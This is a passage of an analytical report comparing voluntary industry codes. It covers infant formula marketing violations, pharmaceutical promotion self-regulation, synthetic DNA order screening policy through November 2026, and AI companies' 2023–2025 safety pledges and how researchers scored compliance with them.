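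Taylor (1998), in *Violations of the international code of marketing of breast milk substitutes*, used random sampling to survey pregnant women and mothers of babies up to six months old at health facilities in one city in each of Bangladesh, Poland, South Africa and Thailand. Interviewers asked the women whether they had received free samples, and asked health workers about samples and gifts from companies. In Bangkok, 97 of 370 mothers (26%) had received a free sample of formula, a bottle or a teat, compared with 1 of 385 in Dhaka. The share of health facilities that had received free samples they were not using for research or professional evaluation ranged from 8% to 50% across the four cities.

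Bangladesh's law on formula marketing may explain the difference, since Thailand had only a voluntary code. But Bangkok was also much richer, and a company has little reason to give samples to mothers who can't afford to buy formula afterwards. Comparing two cities at one moment can't separate these explanations.

A later comparison in West Africa casts doubt on the legal explanation. Researchers visited health facilities and shops in Burkina Faso, which had a law, and Togo, which had none, and found similar levels of violations. Six of the 43 health facilities had received donated breast-milk substitutes, and 148 (90%) of the health workers interviewed had never heard of the Code. Nurses who don't know that a gift is forbidden are unlikely to refuse or report it, even where a law exists. Neither country had a survey from before the Burkinabè law, so Burkina Faso may have started with more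 violations and improved.

More recent surveys have found extensive promotion. Lutter, Hernández-Cordero and colleagues, in *Violations of the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes*, combined eight national studies that used the same WHO and UNICEF protocol. Of 3,124 pregnant women and mothers, 64% had seen or heard promotion of products covered by the Code in the previous six months. Becker, Zambrano and colleagues (2022), in *Global evidence of persistent violations of the International Code*, found 153 studies of exposure to violations between 1981 and 2021, from at least 95 countries.

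WHO, UNICEF and the advertising agency M&C Saatchi separately surveyed 8,500 parents in eight countries, and more than half reported exposure to formula marketing. According to TRT World's *Baby formula milk makers still using 'unethical' marketing techniques*, the share was 97% of women in China, 92% in Vietnam and 84% in the United Kingdom. Much of this marketing breached the Code, but exposure is a less precise measure than violation, because a woman who remembers an advertisement may not remember which product it was for.

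These surveys can't show the Code's effect because they have no baseline from the 1970s or comparison group, but they do rule out the claim that concern for reputation made the industry comply.

### Toddler milk and the move online

In countries that restrict advertising for infant formula, such as the United Kingdom and Australia, companies advertised milk for older babies instead. Infant formula is for the first six months, follow-up formula is for six to 12 months, and growing-up milk is for children over one. Companies maintained that the milk for older babies was a weaning food and did not replace breast milk, but many mothers did not understand the distinction. Manufacturers often give the whole range the same name and similar packaging, numbered by stage, so an advertisement for stage 3 reminds parents of stage 1.

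The Access to Nutrition Initiative (ATNI), a non-profit organisation that ranks food companies, measured this shift in its *BMS Marketing Index 2024* (2024). It recorded 1,614 breaches of the Code in China, Germany, Indonesia, Vietnam and the United States, of which 893 (55%) involved growing-up milks. ATNI suggests that this reflects stricter regulation of infant and follow-up formula. If so, companies moved to milk for older children more because of binding rules than because of reputation.

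Of the 1,614 breaches, 980 (61%) were in online media or online shops, 496 (31%) were on product labels, and only 138 (9%) were in traditional media, mostly television. WHO and its partners also found company executives setting up or joining mothers' groups on messaging apps, according to TRT World. Companies can reach more mothers online with less risk of getting caught. A campaigner can photograph a billboard but may never see an advertisement that a platform shows only to pregnant women, or a friendly message in a private group. The Code already banned both kinds of promotion.

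Some of the crudest methods, such as sending saleswomen dressed as nurses to maternity wards, became much less common after the 1970s. These methods were easy to see and particularly embarrassing in photographs. Free samples and gifts to health workers have lasted much longer.

### Company scores

ATNI's ranking puts pressure on companies' reputations more systematically, and other organisations now score AI companies in a similar way. ATNI's 2024 edition covers 18 companies that together have about 76% of world sales of breast-milk substitutes, and grades both their written policies and their marketing. A score of 100% would mean full compliance with the Code, later Assembly resolutions and WHO guidance.

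| Company | Total score | Breaches recorded |
|---|---|---|
| FrieslandCampina (Netherlands) | 37% | 105 |
| Danone (France) | between 20% and 33% | 290 |
| Nestlé (Switzerland) | between 20% and 33% | 219 |
| Abbott (United States) | below 10% | 142 |
| Feihe (China) | 0% | 104 |
| Yili (China) | 0% | 81 |

FrieslandCampina had the highest score of the 18 companies, and eight scored zero. Danone had the most breaches, but the totals are a poor guide to which company behaves worst because ATNI did not adjust them for how much each company sells or how many of the five markets it sells in. All of Feihe's and Yili's breaches were in China.

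In 2021 ATNI gave Danone 68% and Nestlé 57%, about twice their 2024 scores or more. B Lab's *Danone Nutricia S.R.L. Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes Disclosure* says the index changed considerably between the two editions, so the scores are not comparable and do not show that the companies have become worse.

Changes in company policy are more informative. Since 2021, FrieslandCampina and Nestlé have both extended their rules to cover infant formula in every market. FrieslandCampina then issued a press release celebrating its score, which Food Business Gulf published. This is reasonable evidence that rankings influence some companies' written policies. FrieslandCampina scored 64% for policies and management but only 37% overall, so its marketing was well behind its policies.

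The ranking had no visible influence on Feihe and Yili, which scored zero in both 2021 and 2024. Only eight of the 18 companies had any policy on marketing these products. A company that sells mainly in China, to customers who have never heard of the index, loses little from a bad score. It can also gain sales when a better-known rival cuts back on promotion.

A ranking has more influence when another institution attaches a consequence to it. B Lab, which certifies companies as socially responsible, used the 2021 index to decide which formula makers were eligible for certification. Campaigners have also started to approach shareholders because, according to *A landscape analysis of investors in the global breast milk substitute industry* (Wood, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), they had so little success in getting companies to comply with the Code.

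### From recommendation to national law

Governments have been slow to turn the Code into law. World Breastfeeding Week, an annual campaign, counted nine governments with the Code in law in 1990 and more than 70 with all or many of its provisions in law in 2006. Scaling Up Nutrition's *The status of national laws to protect and promote breastfeeding are revealed* counts governments with any legal measure, and reports a rise from 103 in 2011 to 135 in 2016.

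By March 2024, 146 of WHO's 194 member states had legal measures covering at least some provisions of the Code, according to WHO and UNICEF's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2024). The two agencies score each country's measures out of 100 and do not count voluntary agreements between a government and industry. Only 33 countries reached the 75 points needed for substantial alignment with the Code. Another 40 were moderately aligned, 73 had included some provisions, and 48 had no legal measures. WHO repeated the assessment in *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026). In the Western Pacific, eight countries were substantially aligned by February 2026 and ten still had no legal measures, according to WHO Western Pacific's *Breastfeeding for a sustainable start in life* (2026).

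Many of these laws leave out practices that companies now rely on. Only 38 countries clearly cover milks for children up to 36 months, and only 34 fully prohibit gifts and incentives to health workers. Enforcement is even weaker. Although 64% of countries with legal measures define sanctions, only 18% specify how to determine and impose them. *Are our babies off to a healthy start?* reviewed 18 European countries and found that 15 had provided for fines, but only Armenia and Turkey had fined a company in the previous three years.

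PMNCH reports that exclusive breastfeeding averages 54% in countries with laws substantially aligned with the Code and 24% in countries with no legal measures. This is a correlation, and governments that pass strong marketing laws may also train midwives or pay for maternity leave. Breastfeeding rates are also an indirect measure of company conduct, since mothers stop for many reasons unrelated to advertising.

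### Codes for promoting medicines

In May 1988 the World Health Assembly endorsed ethical criteria for promoting medicines. These criteria also had no legal force. Under them, companies' claims about a drug should be accurate, balanced and verifiable, and advertisements to doctors should include side effects as well as benefits. Sales representatives' pay should not depend mainly on how much the doctors they visit prescribe.

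Most of this was familiar to the industry. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry had had a code since 1958, and the international federation of drug makers adopted one in 1981, the year of the formula code, when campaigners were calling for a similar WHO code on medicines. As with the Bonn Guidelines and the contracts that came before them, a company could comply with much of the 1988 text without changing anything. The industry's codes also included a complaints procedure, which the WHO criteria lacked.

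Suppose a company sends a British doctor an advertisement in which it claims that a blood pressure drug prevents strokes, although the trial it cites measured only blood pressure. The doctor complains to the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority, which the trade association set up in 1993 to run the scheme separately from its other work. A rival company could also complain, but only after trying to settle the matter directly with the advertiser. The advertiser normally has ten working days to respond, and a panel of the Authority's staff then decides whether the advertisement broke the code. Either side can appeal to a board with an independent legal chair and members from inside and outside the industry.

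If the panel upholds the complaint, the company must withdraw the advertisement and promise in writing to avoid similar breaches. It also pays an administrative charge, which in recent years has been around £3,500 for each matter, or about £12,000 if the company appeals and loses. The Authority publishes the case and names the company. For serious breaches, it can demand an audit or a corrective statement, and the association can suspend or expel a member.

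Sweden relies less on complaints. *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden* describes how an industry-appointed physician actively looks for misleading material and can refer cases to a committee. The trade association appoints all eleven of the committee's ordinary members, six of whom represent industry, but it consults outside bodies about the medical experts and the public's representatives. The Swedish drug regulator has in effect delegated enforcement to the association, although the rules are also binding law. Britain also has laws on drug advertising, so neither country's scheme fully separates the effect of reputation from the effect of law.

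In *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom*, Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015) studied the United Kingdom and Sweden because people often cite them as examples of effective self-regulation. They analysed the rules of each country's scheme and collected data on complaints and rulings from 2004 to 2012. The self-regulatory bodies found companies in breach in 536 cases in the United Kingdom and 597 in Sweden, more than one a week in each country. The resulting charges were about 0.005% of the industry's annual sales in the United Kingdom and 0.014% in Sweden. At the British rate, a company with British sales of £400 million would pay £20,000 a year, which is less than the cost of one sales representative.

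A high number of rulings could mean that the schemes detect most breaches or that companies are not afraid of them, and no one knows how many breaches go unreported. The charges are too small to deter anyone, so any deterrence has to come from publicity, rivals or the law that backs the scheme. Rivals give medicines schemes an advantage over infant formula codes, for which campaigners do most of the monitoring. A competitor's medical staff will read an advertisement closely, know the trial it cites and have a commercial reason to complain.

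In March 2023 the association suspended the Danish company Novo Nordisk for two years, the British scheme's strongest recent penalty. The company had sponsored weight-management courses for health professionals that promoted its obesity drug Saxenda, and had not made its involvement clear enough. The suspension embarrassed Novo Nordisk but did not affect its right to sell medicines, and six months later the company launched another obesity drug, Wegovy, in Britain.

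### Contested readings and national law

Formula companies make two main objections to the violation counts. They argue that campaigners read the Code too broadly, especially on milk for older children. They also argue that they comply with each country's law, which they consider the proper standard because governments were supposed to adapt the Code to their own systems.

The complaint about broad readings has some merit. The 1981 text covers products marketed as replacements for breast milk, and a company could honestly have thought that this excluded milk for a two-year-old. WHO did not clearly state until 2016 that the text included milks for children up to three. A missing sentence on a label also counts as much as a misleading advertisement, and 98% of the labels that ATNI assessed had at least one fault. However, excluding all 893 breaches that involved growing-up milks still leaves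 721 in five countries. Taylor's figures for Bangkok are even harder to dispute, because nobody reads the Code as allowing free samples for mothers.

The appeal to national law is a sound legal defence. ATNI did not assess compliance with local law, so a company could score zero without breaking the law. But Devex's *WHO sounds alarm on unethical aggressive formula milk marketing* reports, in response to companies that say they obey the law, that seven out of eight countries have loopholes in theirs. WHO and UNICEF also describe manufacturers' efforts to weaken and delay such laws, so the loopholes are a poor excuse for the companies responsible.

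Compliance with national law is also the wrong test of whether the Code itself had any effect, since a company that stops advertising because of a government ban may have done nothing in response to the Code. The Code's own influence can be seen only where the law doesn't require the same conduct. Under the Code, companies should follow its provisions there too. FrieslandCampina has partly accepted this principle and now applies its own marketing rules for products for children aged six to 36 months in countries that regulate those products less strictly.

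## Screening of synthetic DNA orders, 2009 to 2026

In 2009, companies that make synthetic DNA wrote their own safety rules for screening, which means checking an order and the customer before shipping any DNA. By 2026, several of these companies were asking Congress to make such rules compulsory. The infant formula industry, by contrast, resisted much of the code that WHO wrote for it.

### What the companies sell and how they screen it

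A biologist who needs a particular gene can send its sequence to a company as a text file, and the company will make the DNA and mail it to her. She no longer has to extract the gene from an organism. Some companies sell whole genes, usually as double-stranded DNA, and others sell oligonucleotides, which are short single strands. A few manufacturers sell benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

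Nearly all customers order synthetic DNA for ordinary scientific reasons. Concern about the rest grew in 2002, when scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had produced infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from a natural virus. Governments restrict who may hold the most dangerous pathogens, and mail-order DNA might let people get around those restrictions. Experts disagree about the size of the risk. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes sceptics who think the need for laboratory skill is still a serious barrier, and others who fear that AI is lowering it.

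When a university researcher orders a gene from a company that follows the industry's main protocol, she gives her institution, shipping address, telephone number and email, and the company checks her name against government lists. Software compares her sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins and with GenBank, a public collection of DNA sequences. If it finds a worrying match, a specialist examines the order, since many harmless sequences resemble dangerous ones. The specialist can accept the order, refuse it or ask for more information about the customer. For a sequence from a regulated pathogen, the company also verifies her identity independently and asks what she plans to do with it.

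The company keeps its records for at least eight years and may alert the authorities to a suspicious order, as the trade magazine GEN reported when the protocol appeared. In the United States, the usual contact is the FBI.

Customers who receive synthetic DNA can't tell whether the provider screened their order. This makes screening much harder for outsiders to check than clinical trial registration or infant formula advertising.

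### How rival firms agreed on a protocol

Some companies screened orders long before they had a common rule. Blue Heron Biotech, an American firm founded in 1999, agreed to test screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that companies feared they might commit a crime by filling an innocent order.

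In June 2006 *The Guardian* reported that many companies did not screen their orders, or screened them only sometimes. That summer Blue Heron and six other firms formed a consortium. According to Epstein and colleagues, the firms wanted to prevent misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation before an accident or attack led to a bad law. The group depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

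A second group, founded by five German firms in 2007, began drafting a code of conduct that required human experts to examine suspicious matches, which was expensive. In the summer of 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt in Germany and DNA2.0 in the United States, proposed a cheaper alternative. Software would check orders against a preselected list of dangerous sequences that the companies would update, and no human would review the results. Critics objected that this would catch less than the methods many firms already used, and the two companies had withdrawn the plan by September.

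On 19 November 2009, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its Harmonized Screening Protocol had five parts: sequence screening, customer screening, record keeping, refusal and reporting of orders, and compliance with existing law. It also required an expert to review worrying matches.

This episode is the best evidence that a common code changed what companies were willing to promise. Two large firms had a commercial reason to prefer the cheaper method, but committed to the more expensive one within months. The protocol probably changed less for the other firms, because the German group's very similar code already matched the practice of many providers.

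The prospect of government rules also influenced the protocol's timing. A federal working group had been considering guidance since 2007, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft eight days after the consortium's announcement. Like the biotechnology industry's bioprospecting guidelines, the protocol was partly an attempt to shape rules that companies expected.

### The claim that five firms made 80% of synthetic DNA

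The founders of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium claimed approximately 80% of worldwide gene synthesis capacity in their own press release, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Another version of the release attributes the estimate to the companies. Accounts of the consortium often describe the figure as a share of the market. The day after the release, *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009) reported it as "an 80% share of the synthetic DNA market".

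Capacity is what a company's equipment could produce, which may differ from what it sells. The release also referred only to gene synthesis. Epstein and colleagues note that in 2006 most vendors supplied short oligonucleotides and gene-length DNA was a small part of the market. If that was still true in 2009, five firms with 80% of gene synthesis capacity could have had a far smaller share of all synthetic DNA sales. The original claim is plausible for the largest firms in a young industry, but the only evidence for it is their own statement, and the claim about market share has no better support.

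The figure is also out of date, because many firms have entered the business since 2009 and the consortium has grown. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (2017) announced that it had added Bioneer in Korea, BGI's gene synthesis company in China and the University of Edinburgh's Genome Foundry.

Even an accurate figure for the share of capacity covered by the protocol would not show how many suppliers screen. If five of an industry's 100 firms produced 80% of the DNA and screened every order, while the other 95 screened nothing, the protocol would cover 80% of production but only 5% of suppliers. The share of suppliers matters more for security, because a customer refused by one company can try another.

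### Government guidance in 2010 and 2023

HHS issued its final guidance in October 2010. It advised sellers of double-stranded DNA to verify each customer, look for warning signs, compare each order with lists of regulated pathogens and toxins, and contact the FBI if they could not resolve a concern. It was voluntary even for companies that sold to federally funded laboratories.

Some people in the industry complained that the HHS guidance set a lower standard than companies had already accepted. If so, the consortium's members could comply with most of it without changing anything. They did adjust their protocol to it, and wrote in the 2017 edition that the protocol was meant to help ensure broad compliance with the guidance. By then, company practice and government guidance had influenced each other, so it is hard to attribute the members' conduct to either one alone.

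The government took 13 years to revise the guidance. The October 2023 version also covered other kinds of DNA and RNA, and lowered the minimum length that should be screened from 200 units of sequence to 50. It extended screening beyond official lists of pathogens to any "sequence of concern", meaning one that contributes to a toxin or to an organism's ability to cause disease. It also gave duties to universities, resellers, users and makers of benchtop machines.

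Companies and scientists had told HHS that this definition was ambiguous and that a government database would make screening cheaper and more consistent. In the final text, HHS acknowledged that a complete database might not yet exist. Two conscientious firms could therefore read the same guidance and flag different orders. The 2010 version had avoided some of this difficulty by relying on lists of organisms that the law already regulated, but it left out dangerous sequences from organisms not on those lists.

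Britain published similar voluntary guidance in October 2024. It recommends that providers verify every customer, ask for updated details every 18 months and keep records of sensitive orders for at least three years. That year the International Organization for Standardization included screening in a technical standard for making double-stranded DNA. A laboratory or drug company can name such a standard in a purchasing contract, which is simpler than writing its own definition of adequate screening.

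### What 17 years of voluntary screening achieved

In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genomics research institute, found that voluntary compliance with the HHS guidance was pervasive. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies. The companies generally treated every order as potentially dangerous until they had checked it, but their methods varied in sensitivity, as did the way they evaluated those methods. Companies that agree to be interviewed about security are likely to be more careful than those that decline.

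*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 major providers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones still did so inconsistently. Tests that year found weaknesses in providers' screening, although the consortium called the best-known study misleading and said its members had screened correctly.

Nobody has published a reliable industry-wide percentage for screening, but supporters of screening are still setting targets for it, which suggests that coverage is incomplete. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests.

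Voluntary screening produced a working method. Companies learned how to combine software, expert review and customer checks at commercial speed, and governments later built their own rules from the same parts. It also produced a group of large firms that have kept screening, despite the expense, without a general law requiring it. It is less clear how much of their screening is due to the protocol, because several founding members had screened before 2009 and all of them had reason to fear liability if they supplied an attacker. The protocol has failed most clearly among firms that never joined. They tend to be smaller and less well known, so they have less reputation to lose, and outsiders cannot easily see that they are not screening.

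### The price of screening and the firms that skip it

Gammack, writing as a DNA provider in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, says that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away revenue. He gives no cost per order, and Epstein and colleagues also describe the expense only in general terms. They attribute it to the specialists who have to investigate matches, many of which turn out to be false alarms. The software is cheap to run, and some of it is free.

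These figures are invented to illustrate the cost of screening. A company receives 1,000 orders and screens them with software that costs $1 an order. The software flags 3% of the orders, and a specialist who costs $75 an hour spends two hours on each flagged order.

- Software: 1,000 × $1 = $1,000
- Specialist review: 30 × 2 × $75 = $4,500
- Screening cost per order: $5,500 ÷ 1,000 = $5.50

If the average order sells for $150, screening costs 3.7% of the price. If cheaper technology cuts the price to $50 and specialists still earn the same, screening costs 11%. A company that would otherwise make a 10% profit, or $5 on a $50 order, would lose 50 cents on it. A competitor with the same equipment and no screening could charge $5.50 less and ship without delay the orders that screening would have flagged.

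The actual numbers will differ between companies, but stakeholders described the same trend as the example in comments to HHS in 2020. They reported that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making oligonucleotides as synthesis became cheaper.

A company that skips screening free-rides on the industry's good name, which the consortium's members pay to protect. Gammack calls voluntary screening largely an "honor system" and warns that some provider will eventually choose guaranteed revenue over voluntary guidance.

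This explains why companies that already screen want a law, which would add little to their costs but a good deal to those of competitors that don't screen. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) lists life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials among the other signatories.

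The companies have further reasons to want a federal law. A common legal standard could help a careful firm defend itself if a customer misused its product, and it would be easier to follow than different rules in each state. Mehta and Hopkins also warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more orders, so badly designed rules could drive out small competitors that screen responsibly. The large firms' complaint about undercutting may still be true, but this risk is a reason to look closely at the rules they propose.

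### Universities and funders as buyers

A government that cannot easily regulate DNA sellers can instead set conditions for the buyers it funds. In December 2006, the US government's biosecurity advisory board proposed that federally funded researchers buy only from companies that screen orders. The Venter Institute made the same suggestion in 2015, arguing that these researchers made up so much of the market that companies would have a strong incentive to screen.

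California acted first, with a 2022 law that required the California State University, and asked the University of California, to write purchasing guidance favouring companies with safeguards. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Nucleic Acid Synthesis Policies*, the University of California told staff to check whether a supplier met the IGSC's criteria or offered equivalent protection, which the supplier could show by completing a form. Criteria that companies had pledged to follow thus became part of a university's purchasing rules. A stricter bill in Maryland, with certification and fines for sellers, failed in 2021 after the state's technology association argued for federal rules instead.

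The federal government followed in April 2024 with the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Like the NIH's rules for recombinant DNA half a century earlier, it attached a condition to research grants, but this condition concerned what researchers bought. From 26 April 2025, federally funded life scientists were to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA synthesizers only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers had to screen orders, verify customers who wanted sequences of concern, report suspicious purchases and keep records for three years.

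*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a second stage, due on 13 October 2026, that would have lowered the screening threshold from 200 units to 50 and covered dangerous sequences from unregulated organisms.

A supplier could satisfy the framework by declaring that it complied, either on its website or in a statement to the customer and the funding agency. Johns Hopkins kept a list of suppliers that had done so. But the government had no procedure for checking these declarations, so companies had a stronger reason to say they screened than to screen well. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which led to the framework, had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop technical standards and the Department of Homeland Security to develop tests. Neither had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

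On 5 May 2025, nine days after the purchasing rule was due to start, Trump signed an order calling for a new policy within 90 days. Accounts differ on whether the old policy stayed in force. Epstein and colleagues treat it as rescinded. ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, states on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that agencies "will revise or replace" it, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* concludes that it stayed in force until that happened.

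The new policy missed its deadline by 15 months, and researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they did not know which rules applied. In October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram 2026) still advised companies to prepare for the second stage on 13 October, although the government had not issued the guidance they needed to implement it.

The interval could have shown how much screening depended on federal money. If companies screened only to keep federally funded customers, some should have stopped once the funding condition was in doubt. No one keeps a regular count of the companies that screen, so it is impossible to tell whether any did.

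### The national policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Like the 2024 framework, it regulates sellers through their customers, but it replaces self-attestation with outside checks. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, HHS will work with the Department of Agriculture to publish a list of "Adherent Suppliers". Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy from that list.

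To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more units to a screener that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, the same period as in the consortium's 2009 protocol. NIST will set the standards and decide how to identify sequences of concern, which should reduce the differences that the 2023 guidance created between companies. It will also test screeners and suppliers itself.

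According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a recipient can lose its funding immediately for violating the policy and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities good reason to control purchases centrally. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it, when a recipient has falsely claimed to comply.

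The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the policy will not be fully in force until October 2027. Until then, no one can use it to judge whether verified screening works better than a declaration.

Biologists who study these risks gave the policy cautious approval. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays a *Science* report in which Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would receive enough money for so much work in so little time. This matters because NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding, and without its standards and tests the new system would be little better than self-attestation. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies to new benchtop machines and only encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old ones.

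### Private customers and the pending laws

The policy does not cover companies, laboratories or individuals that buy DNA with private money. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that the policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders but cannot make them do so. A supplier with both covered and uncovered customers may find it simpler to screen everyone than to run two systems. A supplier that sells only to privately funded customers has no such reason to screen, and can still undercut those that do.

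The size of the gap is uncertain. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding, but notes that no official figures exist. The Johns Hopkins center cautions that predictions of the framework's reach omit research on products such as biofuels, textiles and perfumes. Mehta and Hopkins name pharmaceutical companies among the main buyers, along with universities and contract research firms, so private money may pay for more than a quarter of purchases.

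They also estimate that the United States accounts for 30–40% of purchases worldwide. If three-quarters of American spending came from federally funded buyers, the policy would directly cover about 23–30% of the world market (0.75 × 30–40%). Its influence could be greater, since foreign companies that want to sell to American universities must also qualify.

Two bills in Congress could close the gap within the United States. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced one of them, S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026, with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar as co-sponsor. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that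 it would apply to every provider selling to American customers and establish audits and adversarial tests.

The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August 2026, and Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Neither bill had become law by mid-November. NTI wants lawmakers to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends, so sponsors would have to introduce the combined text as a new bill. Unlike the November policy, a statute would survive a change of president unless Congress repealed it.

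The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would go further than the American policy by covering every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union. National authorities would audit providers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the Act to be adopted in 2027. A New Zealand bill with a similar requirement has stalled in a dispute over its rules on genetically modified organisms.

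China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, but it has no national guidance on screening. Large Chinese companies such as BGI have joined the IGSC, and the American purchasing rule gives exporters another reason to screen. Providers that sell only within China have no comparable incentive.

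## What AI companies pledged from 2023 to 2025 and what they did

Governments pressed for the first big AI pledges, whereas DNA companies wrote their own screening protocol before the American government issued guidance. The White House secured eight safety commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, and two international texts followed within ten months. Companies face no legal penalty for ignoring the commitments or either text.

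### The White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts

The White House commitments are a pledge because each company publicly accepted them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so in July 2023, eight more companies in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, which means having people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights, the files that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. Other promises were to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' capabilities and limits, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the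 same issues came into force.

The July version covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, which included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

Some of the wording is fairly precise. For example, only employees whose jobs require it should have access to the weights. Other parts are so loose that almost any company could claim to comply, such as the promises to advance privacy and protect children. The White House also created no procedure for checking compliance, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

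Later in 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, after talks known as the Hiroshima process. It contains 11 commitments on subjects such as risk management, data protection and public reporting, but it is a guideline because companies did not sign it as they signed the White House text. The OECD runs a reporting scheme for the code. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, companies answer a questionnaire on seven areas of safety and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Outsiders can compare a company's answers with the conduct they can see, but the answers are the company's own account. The best evidence on what companies did concerns the two pledges.

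The second pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, dates from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to it, including Mistral from France, Naver from South Korea, G42 from Abu Dhabi and Zhipu from China. In the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the most concrete demand is that each company publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

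A company's framework should set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so. But companies could change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly, and they could withhold details that were too commercially sensitive.

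The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments also affirmed a list of current best practices that closely matches the eight White House commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments, so this part of the Seoul text added almost nothing to what those nine had pledged.

### How researchers scored the White House pledge

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording, which gave them 480 scores to assign across 16 companies. For each score, they searched the company's own blog posts, technical reports, policies and model documentation up to 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They did not use press reports or leaks.

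Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. All four then discussed the rest. They attributed much of the disagreement to the pledge, which was often unclear about what it required or how it applied to a particular company.

The researchers rejected some companies' claims to have complied. Salesforce, which sells business software, pointed to its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws. The company received no point because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta argued that it had shared information about risks by publishing documents on its models. The researchers counted those documents as public reporting, and gave points for information sharing only if a company shared something that was not already public.

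A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public proof, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its weights well and say nothing about it, because describing its defences could help a thief.

The scores can also be too generous. A company could earn a point by publishing evidence of a relevant step, however small, and the researchers gave credit even when the company's other conduct conflicted with that step. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

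### An average of 53%

The average score was 53%, or 52% in Wang and colleagues' conference version. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

| When the company signed | Companies and scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, members of the Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67% | 74% |
| July 2023, not a member | Inflection 37% | 37% |
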